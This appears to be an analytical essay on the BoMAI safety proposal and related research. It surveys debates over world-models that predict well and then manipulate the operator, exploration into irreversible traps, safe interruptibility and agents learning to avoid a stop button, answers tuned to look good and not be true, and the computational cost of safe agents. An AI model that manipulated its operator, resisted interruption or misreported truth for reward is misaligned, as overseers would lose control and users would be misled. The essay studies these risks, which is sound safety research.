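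Suppose the truth is an endless string of zeros with a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, and 1,023 rivals have the same weight. Rival $k$ predicts a one at step $k$ and zeros everywhere else. If ties break the wrong way, an agent that follows the most probable model follows rival $k$ at each step $k$ and makes 1,023 errors in a row. The mixture averages the predictions of all the hypotheses that are still possible, and only one of them predicts a one at any given step. The probabilities it gives to wrong outcomes therefore add up to about 6.5 over the whole run. If each weight were $2^{-1000}$ and the number of rivals grew to match, the agent that follows one model could make about $10^{301}$ errors.

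This example is contrived, and a sensible prior may not give so many rivals as much weight as the truth. The No Grue Assumption in the May 2019 version was meant to rule out something similar.

### Hypotheses that predict well and then turn harmful

The longest dispute in the thread was over whether some hypotheses of this kind could be the most probable for a less contrived reason. The worry comes from an argument Christiano made in 2016. Wei Dai's version began with quantum physics, which, as far as anyone knows, takes exponential time to simulate on an ordinary computer. The true physics of the room might therefore incur such a large speed penalty that it wouldn't become the most probable model within any practical time.

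Wei Dai suggested that the leading model might instead be a program that simulates an alien superintelligence. The aliens would want influence over the universe in which BoMAI is running. They would find fast methods for predicting the operator and output correct predictions for a long time, which would give their program a high posterior weight. BoMAI plans with whichever model is leading, even though the aliens exist only within that model. They would then change their predictions so that BoMAI showed the operator a message that took control of his mind.

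Christiano pointed out that the theorem allows the aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times, and that it assumes nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. The number of such programs ahead of the true one can grow exponentially with the true program's length, as the 1,023 rivals illustrate.

Cohen answered that the aliens' prediction method is itself a program in the prior. Running it directly is faster than simulating aliens who decide to run it, so the direct program should win. Wei Dai agreed that the direct program would be faster but thought it could be much longer. He compared the problem to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that solves each problem as it comes up, since a list of all the solutions would be far longer. Similarly, a program that leads to a clever predictor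 might be shorter than the predictor's own code. Cohen paid $120, his largest prize, for this line of objection.

A commenter on Wei Dai's side later put the argument in terms of bits. Suppose that the laws of physics take $n$ bits to state, while a good fast approximation takes $N$ bits, with $N$ much larger than $n$. A program that contains the approximation has to include all $N$ bits, whereas reasoners who work out the laws from $n$ bits can then derive the approximation themselves. The reply was that a plain search procedure could do this too, without any goals of its own, and that useful algorithms tend to have short descriptions. When asked for a concrete procedure that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on both speed and length, the defender said he had no specific algorithm in mind. The argument for such a procedure and the claim that the aliens' program would be short both rested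 only on intuition.

Cohen also thought that planning with one model helped. He suspected that harmful hypotheses in a Bayes mixture could take over the world with a combined weight of 1/10 or even 1/50, whereas in BoMAI a hypothesis has no influence unless it has the most weight. Christiano didn't see why this would help, because if most of the weight belongs to harmful hypotheses, the top one is probably harmful too.

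Rohin Shah, another commenter, described a model whose false predictions might never be tested. It correctly predicts the results of any action the mentor might take and of the one action it steers BoMAI toward, but it can falsely predict zero reward for other actions. Because BoMAI never takes those actions, Shah thought the model could plausibly remain BoMAI's top-ranked model forever. It could also save computation by not simulating them. Cohen answered that if the model selects its one action for the effects on the outside world, then its predicted rewards depend on outside events, and the Useless Computation Assumption excludes it. If it selects the action for other reasons, it is harmless by the paper's definition. The theorem withstands this objection only if the assumption holds.

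### Setting the penalty

A strong speed penalty should disfavour programs that simulate whole civilisations, but it also disfavours every good model of the world. Wei Dai pointed out that with a very small $\beta$ (a very strong penalty), the leading model would just copy random bits to its output. As $\beta$ increases, the leading models get slower and more intelligent, and at some point one of them may be a harmful reasoner. He knew of no argument that any range of $\beta$ makes BoMAI both safe and useful, and no way to find such a range, since trial and error wouldn't be safe.

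A simplified calculation shows what the range depends on. Let each computation step cost $\lambda=\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits. A harmless predictor takes $T$ steps per episode, while a harmful rival that makes the same predictions takes $(1+r)T$ steps and has a description $D$ bits shorter. The harmless predictor stays ahead of the rival if $\lambda rT>D$. It gets ahead of cruder models once the data favour it by more than its own penalty of roughly $\lambda T$ bits. If the evidence so far amounts to $E$ bits, a penalty is both safe and useful when

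$$\frac{D}{r}\ <\ \lambda T\ <\ E.$$

Suppose $D=1000$ and $E$ is a million. If the rival takes twice as long ($r=1$), any penalty between a thousand and a million bits works. If it takes only 0.05% longer, the penalty would have to exceed two million bits, which is above the million-bit limit, so no setting works yet.

Much of the thread was in effect about the sizes of $r$ and $D$. Cohen was 97% confident that running a method on a simulated computer, as the aliens must, makes it at least twice as slow, and 75% confident that simulating the evolution of life adds an egregious slowdown. The other side replied that a harmful program could avoid almost all of the slowdown by having the method's most time-consuming loop built in. But each built-in routine makes the program longer. If every routine is built in, the program becomes the ordinary predictor plus an instruction to turn harmful, which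 is longer than the predictor alone. The thread left open whether some program in between is both short enough and fast enough.

In the formula, $E$ grows as the agent collects data, while the penalty applies to the steps per episode and stays the same. As one commenter noted, this means that for any $\beta$ above 0, BoMAI eventually converges to the most accurate model available. A strong penalty only delays this convergence. If an accurate model gains one bit per episode on its cruder competitors, a penalty of $10^{12}$ bits delays it by $10^{12}$ episodes. The reply in the thread was that the penalty doesn't have to outweigh accuracy, only a harmful model's advantage in simplicity. Under the paper's assumptions, one value of $\beta$ does this for all harmful models, but nobody knows that value.

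One suggestion was to start with a very strong penalty and relax it gradually. The objection was that a designer who doesn't know how wide the safe range is could still overshoot it. In a more detailed proposal, the designer keeps $\beta$ at a safe value and, once there is enough data for human-level performance, excludes world-models that use fewer than $s$ steps per episode. The designer then raises $s$ by a small factor each episode until the agent performs well enough. If every harmful model takes at least some fixed factor longer than its harmless counterpart, a small enough increase should reach the harmless one first. This would remove the long wait, but it depends on the same unknown factor, and its proposer said it needed more careful thought.

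Cohen's fallback was that with a safe $\beta$, any mistake in his reasoning about fast approximate models would make BoMAI useless rather than dangerous. This is reasonable, but it assumes that $\beta$ is safe. The later versions penalise memory instead of time and have the same gap, because their theorem doesn't specify how small $\beta$ has to be.

### Harmful hypotheses in imitation learning

The same dispute arises for systems that learn to imitate people, because they also have to make predictions, about what a person would do next. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. One is Christiano's argument from 2016, which they call the Cartesian Demon Argument, and another is that a system might behave well in training only to deceive its developers. According to the abstract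 of an earlier version, most of the six involve a subroutine that takes over the imitator's behaviour for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter conclude that advanced imitators would likely not cause extinction. This conclusion is only about the likelihood of extinction, so it doesn't estimate how often an imitator might go wrong.

Further training can remove whatever safety an imitator has. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines a common safeguard in which developers train an agent for reward but penalise it for diverging from a trusted policy. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which BoMAI uses to measure information gain. In current language models, the "trusted" policy is itself a predictive model. The paper shows that if this model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, the penalty does not reliably control an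 advanced agent.

The inequality behind the mixture's good error bound is also one reason to expect unsafe behaviour. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the person would, from now on, act in some harmful way. An agent that acts exactly that way then has a total divergence of at most $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, however long it runs. If the harmful behaviour earns enough extra reward, a fixed penalty of this size won't deter the agent.

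## What is eventual safety worth when a mistake cannot be undone?

BoMAI's safety theorem allows any finite number of unsafe episodes before the safe period begins. That may be tolerable when a mistake reduces the agent's reward and the agent learns from it, but not when a mistake kills everyone. Suppose the safe period begins at episode $i_0$, and each earlier episode has a one in a thousand chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If $i_0$ is 1,000, the chance of reaching the safe period is about 37%. If $i_0$ is 10,000, it is about 1 in 22,000.

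### Safety by trial and error

In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano told Cohen that this kind of asymptotic safety was easier to get than Cohen made it sound, under an implicit assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time. Christiano also thought that BoMAI needed no special defence against $\nu^\dagger$, the memory-cell model, because every attempt at tampering would count against that model.

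The same argument works for almost any harmful model. Suppose such a model starts with 1,000 times the weight of the accurate one. Each time the agent acts on the harmful model's false prediction of reward, that model assigns the actual result half the probability that the accurate model does. Since $2^{10}=1024$, the accurate model has more weight after ten attempts. Additional harmful models would lead to more attempts, but still finitely many.

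The theorem would still hold if the algorithm tried to take over the world ten times and failed each time. Christiano pointed out that Cohen's proof assumes the algorithm can run as intended for arbitrarily many rounds, without corruption of its memory. A successful attempt would violate this assumption, so the theorem would no longer apply.

Cohen wanted a design that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way, and considered letting the mentor control the first $E$ episodes. In the March 2019 version, $i_0$ was the later of two times: when models like $\nu^\dagger$ had fallen behind, and when the leading model had become accurate about the agent's own behaviour. If $E$ is large enough, models like $\nu^\dagger$ fall behind while the mentor is still in control. But raising $E$ also delays when the leading model becomes accurate, so the agent might still be unsafe for a period after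 the handover.

Cohen argued that during that period the agent would be dangerous only if it were confused, like a self-driving car. He couldn't think of a model that was both dangerous and likely to be in the lead then, but he gave that failure little weight because it had taken him months to notice $\nu^\dagger$.

Cohen's approach has an advantage over trial and error because, if his assumptions hold, the prior deals with $\nu^\dagger$ without any attempt at tampering. But his proof also relies on experience to correct the inaccurate models that may lead after the handover, and an agent acting on an inaccurate model can do irreversible harm too.

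### Two doors

*AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of idealised agents, describes a trap as a state with very low reward and no way out. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. Every action earns 1 behind door A and 0 behind door B, and the agent cannot go back through either door.

If the agent goes through door B, its shortfall is 1 on that step and $0-0=0$ on every later step. It is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, just like an agent behind door A, even though it has lost everything it could have gained.

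So far the definition only fails to penalise the trap, but with a small change to the example, it requires the agent to enter. Suppose the agent earns 1/2 per step for as long as it stays in the corridor, and there is only one door. In one environment the door leads to reward 0 forever, and in another to reward 1 forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart from the corridor. An agent that never opens the door falls short by 1/2 forever in the good environment, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in both must eventually open it, with probability 1. In the bad environment it then stays in the trap, where it again counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also argues that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be hidden treasure inside.

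### An agent that tries everything

In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues extend this argument from one door to everything an agent could do. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They also assume that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, the value of maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption).

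In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must repeat infinitely often any behaviour that a program could specify, such as pressing an unlabelled switch. Suppose that the agent presses the switch in this situation exactly seven times. Some computable environment matches the real one until the eighth press and then gives maximal reward forever. Everything the agent ever sees fits this environment, where another press would have a value of 1, but the agent keeps earning less than that by some fixed margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the premise. The same argument rules out every other finite number of presses.

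Now suppose that some behaviour has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent whenever the situation arises. The agent will try it again and again, and

$$P[\text{the agent survives } n \text{ separate tries}]\le(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

At $\varepsilon=1/100$, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and it goes to 0 as the tries continue. This leads to the theorem that, for any event, the probability is 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, from some time on, no recognisable situation keeps giving the agent a fixed chance of causing the event. The event can be the agent's destruction or a disaster for the people around it. For weakly optimal agents such as Thompson sampling, the result covers only situations that keep taking up a positive share of the agent's time.

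Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They concede that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, but argue that a person or an autopilot in that position must have lost a great deal of ability. Their definition also covers an agent whose operators keep making its surroundings safer, so that the $n$th opportunity for its destruction carries a risk of at most $1/(100n^2)$. The risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so destruction counts as inaccessible, yet the agent may be as capable as ever. Its total risk over all time is below 2%.

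The theorem also does not specify when destruction occurs. Like BoMAI's, it is a limit result, so an agent could run safely for longer than any machine will last and still satisfy it. The paper's experiment shows that destruction can come early, at least in a dangerous enough environment. Cohen and colleagues ran several agents in a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

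A fourth agent, Mentee, avoided the traps by leaving exploration to a mentor, as BoMAI does. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the three explorers and more than its mentor, while handing the mentor about 7% of the steps. Assuming that the mentor knows every trap is generous outside a grid. The guarantee also covers only Mentee's exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

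Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret under this assumption fall into traps if the environment has any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but an agent that meets it is still doomed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that work on safe exploration needs a different goal, and they suggest performing at least as well as a mentor, which is known to be achievable.

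An agent that gives up on asymptotic optimality can simply stop exploring. In an example from the paper, action 0 always pays 1/2, while action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else never pays. The agent gives "never" a prior weight of 1/2 and discounts with $\gamma=0.9$. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the weight of "never" rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most

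$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455 .$$

The best policy is now to take action 0 forever. If action 1 would have started giving reward at step 1,000, the agent never learns this. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable when exploration can be fatal. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

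How much this matters depends on how common traps are. In the discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a commenter proposed assuming that some baseline policy never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time needed to get back. Another replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. The first commenter thought the assumption could hold approximately, because most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences. That seems plausible for ordinary actions, but an asymptotically optimal agent also tries unreasonable ones.

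### A stop button that works in the limit

One response to dangerous exploration is to let a human stop the agent. But a learning agent may discover that being stopped reduces its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it receives nothing. An attempt to carry in a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors.

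They address this by treating an interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of its task. When the operator presses the button at step $t$, the agent switches with probability $\theta_t$ to an interruption policy, which might make it step back from a cliff, and otherwise carries on. A policy is safely interruptible if, for any interruptions, there is some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which the agent still learns to act optimally, assuming nobody will interrupt it again. Optimality here is asymptotic, in its strong or weak form.

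In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the requirement as the agent not learning to avoid future interruptions. He treats this as part of the larger problem of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property. It estimates the future reward for each action in each state. After every step it updates the estimate using the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action, so a forced stop doesn't count as a loss. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action the agent actually takes, so forced stops lower the estimate.

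Orseau and Armstrong give a two-state example of how this goes wrong. In state 1, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 and move to state 2. In state 2, it keeps earning 1 per step unless an interruption forces an action that earns 0. With $\gamma=0.5$ and no interruptions, staying has a total discounted value of 1.8 and moving has a value of 2. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. They fix this by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, another large family of learning algorithms, have the same problem and sometimes a similarly simple fix.

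Since $\theta_t$ is below 1 until the limit, the agent must sometimes ignore the button. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and an agent that always stopped at the edge of the cliff would never learn what is beyond it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) criticises the method for working only if $\theta_t$ changes slowly enough.

Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the agent ignores the button on its $n$th visit to a state with probability $c'/\sqrt n$. When it does, it picks an action at random with probability $c/\sqrt n$. Suppose there are two actions, the operator presses the button on every visit, and $c=c'=1$. In the first million visits, the agent ignores about 2,000 presses. In only about seven of these cases does it take an action that neither the interruption policy nor its current estimate favours. Setting $c'=0.01$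 cuts the ignored presses to about 20, but it also cuts the expected number of such tries to 0.07, so the agent has probably never made one. Some other schedules are much slower. For an idealised agent that learns every computable deterministic environment, Orseau and Armstrong set the probability of obeying a press at step $t$ to $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, this agent still ignores 7% of presses after a million steps, and the figure falls to 1% only after about $10^{43}$ steps.

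A designer who mainly wants the button to work could set $\theta_t=1$ from the start and give up the proof of convergence. Q-learning would still not count a forced stop as a loss. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ can rise faster while preserving some guarantee. They also leave open how to handle announced interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m., which the agent should prepare for without resisting.

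The theorems for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa also assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so they cover only worlds where nothing is irreversible. Yet Orseau and Armstrong suggest using interruptions on a robot whose misbehaviour may have irreversible consequences. Their result for the idealised agent drops this assumption, but that agent keeps exploring at random forever, and its success is judged by weak asymptotic optimality, which an agent stuck in a trap satisfies.

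### Cosmic rays and the right target

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* uses cosmic rays to show that even an agent that correctly learns what people value cannot be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Such an agent must be able to learn almost any set of values, so some finite series of observations would turn it against people. Cosmic rays could randomly flip bits in the agent's memory so that it records exactly those observations.

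Cohen thinks the agent is presumably still safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a low rate that a competent learner can handle. He also says he is willing to take the risk. If the false record needed 1,000 independent flips, each with a probability of $10^{-10}$, its probability would be $10^{-10000}$.

The commenter who proposed a PAC-type bound on time as an alternative expected such bounds to be available in simple environments with finitely many states, but probably not in general ones. Another commenter said that agents that delegate doubtful actions to a trusted advisor are already safe in more than the asymptotic sense. A third thought cosmic rays were only one of many such risks, and found the example useful because it shows that removing every risk from a design would still not make an agent perfectly safe.

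A probability bound is a better target than certainty because it distinguishes a risk of $10^{-10000}$ from a risk of one in ten. But for irreversible harm, the bound has to cover the time both before and after the agent has learned. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a billion steps requires a risk of about $10^{-11}$ per step, if the risk is constant. The bound also has to measure losses from the first step. If it compares the agent only with what it can still achieve, an agent behind door B counts as within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from its second step onwards.

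## Is a safety proof useful if the safe agent needs far more computation?

BoMAI could avoid every irreversible mistake and still make nobody safer, because it needs too much computation for anyone to run. Cohen and colleagues themselves call it "wildly intractable". If developers can build an unsafe agent that does the same work with a tiny fraction of the computation, many will probably use that agent instead, and a proof about BoMAI may not apply to it.

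In the thread under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter turned this into an objection to the limit guarantee itself. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody will run the agent in the limit, so the guarantee matters only as an analogy for how the agent behaves with finite resources.
2. In the limit, the agent is extremely uncompetitive. It spends vastly more computation on each useful result than an agent built without regard to safety.
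3. The agent becomes safe in the limit only because it becomes so uncompetitive.

If all three are true, the guarantee gives no reason to expect safety at any level of computation that people would actually use.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent runs a safety check of $2^t$ operations before its $t$-th action. At a billion operations per second, the check takes about a second at step 30 and 39 billion years at step 90. This agent would do no harm from step 90 onwards, but only because it has in effect stopped acting, and that doesn't show that it is safe at step 20.

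Suppose instead that the check always takes nine times as long as choosing the action. The overhead factor, which is how many times as much computation the safe agent needs to be as useful as the unsafe one, then stays at 10 however long the agent runs. Someone might therefore still want to use the agent that the limit describes.

The commenter therefore asked that anyone who analyses safety in the limit also analyse competitiveness in the same limit. Cohen agreed, but the two still disagreed about whether BoMAI's safety depends on its needing so much computation. Cohen didn't think that becoming uncompetitive was an "ingredient" of BoMAI's safety, although he admitted that he had so far discussed the matter only in a few informal claims in the paper's conclusion.

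### A search against a crowd

BoMAI plans by exhaustive search. With two possible actions per step and $m$ steps per episode, it must compare $2^m$ action sequences, or about $10^{15}$ at $m=50$. The real number is higher because BoMAI's actions are strings of text. Even if each action were a single character from an alphabet of 27, there would be about $4\times10^{71}$ sequences at $m=50$. An exact search would also have to plan for every reply that the operator might give.

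The commenter bet that the result of such a search wouldn't be smarter than a group of $2^m$ humans. An accurate world-model has to simulate the operator for the whole episode, so each evaluation takes at least as much computation as simulating one person for that long. If an episode lasts an hour, the search at $m=50$ takes as much computation as $10^{15}$ hours of simulated human thought, enough to keep a million researchers working full-time for more than half a million years. The researchers could match the result by carrying out the brute-force search themselves, but they would probably think of something better.

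This exchange grew out of an earlier question in the thread. A commenter asked why a designer with a great model of physics and no concern for how much computation is used wouldn't simulate a human and give that person a long time to think. The commenter thought this would be more useful and have fewer safety risks. Cohen answered that BoMAI would be vastly superhuman. The commenter replied that the comparison depends on how long the simulated humans get to think.

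Nobody has shown that a crowd of simulated people would stay sane or well-intentioned for half a million years, so the claim about safety risks is open to doubt. The claim about efficiency is much stronger, because the search is a very poor use of computation for BoMAI as the paper defines it.

Exhaustive planning alone doesn't explain BoMAI's safety, since AIXI also plans exhaustively and isn't safe. BoMAI plans only to the end of the episode, while AIXI looks further ahead, so BoMAI's planning may take less computation. The overhead factor therefore depends on which unsafe agent is used for comparison, and it may be below 1 against AIXI. A developer deciding what to build needs the comparison with a practical agent. Against one that samples a thousand plans and picks the best, the factor is about $10^{12}$ at $m=50$, from planning alone.

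### Cheaper planning

Cohen answered that a practical version would use tree search instead. He acknowledged that he hadn't solved tractable general intelligence, and said the real issue was whether the framework could be competitive. He thought its potential was quite high because BoMAI is basically an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual prior.

The theorem that BoMAI's leading world-model eventually becomes harmless doesn't depend on how the agent plans. In the version that penalises memory, each step of the proof holds for every policy the agent might follow, including one produced by a crude search. A designer can therefore replace the planner without changing the theorem.

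The performance theorem is harder to preserve, because it requires the agent's policy to be at least as good as the mentor's according to the agent's model. The commenter suggested stating an assumption about what the planning algorithm can do, then proving a result for every algorithm that satisfies it. For example, suppose the planner always finds a policy whose predicted reward is at most 0.05 below the mentor's. If the model's predictions are off by at most 0.01 for each policy, the agent's real expected reward is at most 0.07 below the mentor's. As the predictions improve, this gap shrinks to 0.05. The guarantee is weaker than before, but planning might take many orders of magnitude less computation.

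Even a harmless model does not guarantee a harmless agent. Cohen and colleagues reason that an agent is unambitious if it plans with a benign world-model. That is true of exhaustive search, which by definition picks whatever policy the model rates highest. It might not be true of a trained planner, which could contain one of the "optimization daemons" that worried Cohen, a problem he left for later research. The proof therefore doesn't require exhaustive search, as long as the planner really optimises what the model predicts.

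### Rough models first

The world-model is the harder case. BoMAI needs so much computation because its candidate models must include the true environment. The safety proof depends on the same requirement, since it compares harmful models with a perfectly accurate one.

Cohen replied that the agent wouldn't use models that need so much computation for most of its life. Under the speed prior of the March 2019 version, it needs evidence before it gives a slow world-model much weight, so it begins with low-fidelity models of its surroundings and of the mentor. He thought it would far surpass human performance even with these, since people reach human-level performance with very rough simulations of one another. He concluded that the approach was much more competitive than simulating a human and waiting.

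This may well be right about usefulness, but if BoMAI surpasses people while its models are still rough, it does its first superhuman work before the theorem's guarantee applies. The proof shows that the leading model is harmless only once it is accurate to within some small $\varepsilon$. The assumptions about wasted computation or memory are designed for accurate models, and they don't rule out a rough model that is harmful. Before the guarantee applies, there is only Cohen's informal argument for lifetime safety.

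A model that takes little computation to run may still take a lot to find. Suppose a rough model takes 100 bits to describe. There are about $10^{30}$ descriptions of that length, and an agent that picks the most probable model has to rule out the others. Cohen told the commenter that he had a more tractable approach to this search. He put the probability that it was a hugely important idea for AI capabilities at more than 1%, though not very high. He said he would send it privately, so readers of the thread can't judge whether it works or preserves the proof.

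The later versions of BoMAI weaken the reply further, because they penalise memory instead of time. A model with little memory can be extremely slow. For example, a program that counts through every setting of 100 binary cells takes more than $10^{30}$ steps, but the prior would penalise it for only 100 cells. Between episodes, the model may use unlimited memory and time without penalty. The change of prior simplified the safety argument but removed the reason to expect the agent's early models to be fast.

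### The best predictions within k steps

Cohen also sketched a way to apply the theorem itself to a finite computation budget, under the heading "Epistemic status: shady". Among all predictors that use at most $k$ computation steps per timestep, one comes closest to the true probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cohen called its predictions "$k$-optimal subjective probabilities". He argued that these might as well be the true probabilities to an agent that can't compute for more than $k$ steps, because it can't access any finer structure in the world.

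Suppose BoMAI considers only world-models that stay within the budget. The $k$-optimal model then replaces the true environment in the proofs. Cohen thought the same theorems would apply and that the safe period would begin much sooner. The agent would eventually be much less intelligent, but it should be intelligent enough to be practical once the budget exceeded that of a human brain. This would directly answer the objection, since the limit result would then apply to an agent that uses a fixed, feasible amount of computation per step.

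However, the proofs don't carry over as they stand, because the data still come from the real world and not from the $k$-optimal model. The original proof limits the chance that larger models ever overtake the true one, but it relies on the true model giving the correct probabilities, so the same argument doesn't apply to an approximation.

Suppose the budget allows only two models of a fair coin. A harmless model gives heads a probability of 2/3, and a harmful model gives tails a probability of 2/3, so they are equally good approximations. Each head doubles the ratio of the harmless model's weight to the harmful model's, and each tail halves it. The ratio therefore moves up and down at random, and with probability 1 the lead changes infinitely often. A larger penalty on the harmful model in the prior delays its first lead but can't prevent it. If the harmless model starts with 100 times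 the weight, the harmful one takes the lead once there have been seven more tails than heads, which has an even chance of happening within about 110 flips. With a head start of a million to one, it has an even chance of happening within about 900 flips.

Exact ties like this are unusual. If one model is even slightly more accurate, it eventually ranks higher permanently, whatever the prior. The outcome then depends on whether the best $k$-step model is harmless, which its definition doesn't guarantee. It might be harmless for a reason similar to the Useless Computation Assumption: a harmful model has to spend some of its $k$ steps on the world outside the room, which leaves fewer for predicting what happens inside. But that would be a new assumption about approximate models, and it faces the objection from earlier in the thread that a goal-directed reasoner might find better shortcuts than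 a direct predictor.

The exploration bound and the convergence theorem also fail, because both require the true environment to have some prior weight. The $k$-step argument is the most promising of Cohen's replies because it addresses the case that matters, but it only outlines a theorem, which nobody in the thread proved.

### Answers that only look good

Competitiveness depends on more than computation, and Christiano thought the main problem was BoMAI's incentive to give answers that merely look good. He expected to be left behind quickly if he used it in a complicated world full of people whose "more liberal" AI advisers help them do crazy things. Cohen awarded him a $20 prize for the point.

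Wei Dai gave an example in which the answer that earns more reward is not the correct one. A user describes some symptoms to BoMAI and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI will still answer no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and stop its reward. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can only do tasks for which the operator can assign a reward without leaving. For other tasks the overhead factor is in effect infinite, since more computation makes the answers more convincing but not more accurate.

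Cohen had some ideas for extending the range of tasks. One was to replace the operator with an automatic test. BoMAI could propose an amino-acid sequence, and a machine could synthesise the protein, measure its behaviour and set the reward. (He noted that this would put more strain on the sealed box.)

Cohen had originally planned to include another idea in the paper, which was to define a true answer as one that helps a human make accurate predictions. The operator reads BoMAI's answer, then receives a random prediction task, such as whether a certain compound will suppress the activity of a certain protein, and has to respond before leaving. People outside later check the prediction, and BoMAI's reward depends on the score. Under the obvious scoring rule, BoMAI would advise the operator to predict that nothing works, because most things don't. BoMAI might also answer a question about cures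 for cancer by teaching economics, if that was the subject the operator knew least about. Cohen suggested a better scoring rule and prediction tasks related to the question, but said he didn't have much confidence in the approach.

Another commenter pointed out that BoMAI will also never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator into giving the maximum reward. Cohen expected manipulation to be pretty hard compared with most tasks. If it turned out to be easy, he would add a monitor who could watch the operator and set the rewards to zero.

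The agent also needs human labour. The mentor's share is small, because BoMAI asks for help less and less often. Cohen and colleagues note that many copies could share one mentor, and that the owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, though they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement. The operator's work is harder to reduce. To test an answer, the operator may need to ask for objections in a new episode, then for objections to those objections, and so on. With three objections to each claim, the tenth level alone takes about 59,000 episodes.

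### From overhead to delay

Suppose that a certain amount of computation is just enough for an unsafe agent to do some job, and that the safe agent needs $r$ times as much. If the computation that developers can afford grows $g$-fold each year, the safe agent becomes affordable after

$$\frac{\ln r}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

The delay depends on the logarithm of the overhead, so moderate overheads cost surprisingly little time, while exponential ones still cost decades.

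| Overhead factor $r$ | Delay at $g=3$ | Delay at $g=5$ | Delay at $g=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.1 years |
| $2^{50}$ | 31.5 years | 21.5 years | 15.8 years |
| $2^{100}$ | 63.1 years | 43.1 years | 31.5 years |

These growth rates are assumptions. The columns for 3 and 9 follow a hypothetical example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the developer of the Claude models manages catastrophic risks. In that example, computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computation grows ninefold. Better algorithms shorten the delay only if the safe agent can use them too.

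The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which is implausible for the largest overheads. A factor of $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$, and no one can count on hardware and algorithms to improve that much. It also assumes that $r$ stays constant as tasks become harder, but with exhaustive search over two actions per step, $r$ doubles with every step added to the episode. At $g=5$, each additional step therefore adds about five months.

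The delay is a permanent lag, because the unsafe agent improves while the safe one catches up. Faster progress would shorten the lag, but the safe agent would still be just as far behind. If AI research doubled the pace of progress in Anthropic's illustration, effective computation would grow 81-fold in a year, and an overhead of 1,000 would cause a delay of 1.6 years instead of 3.1. But competitors would make as much progress in those 1.6 years as they previously made in 3.1. A developer with ten times the computation of its nearest rival, however, can accept an overhead of 10 without falling behind.

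### What developers are willing to pay

At $g=5$, using a safe agent with an overhead of 1,000 is like pausing for more than four years while everybody else continues. The history of Anthropic's safety policy is some evidence of how developers regard such a pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy set out the safety measures models would need at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

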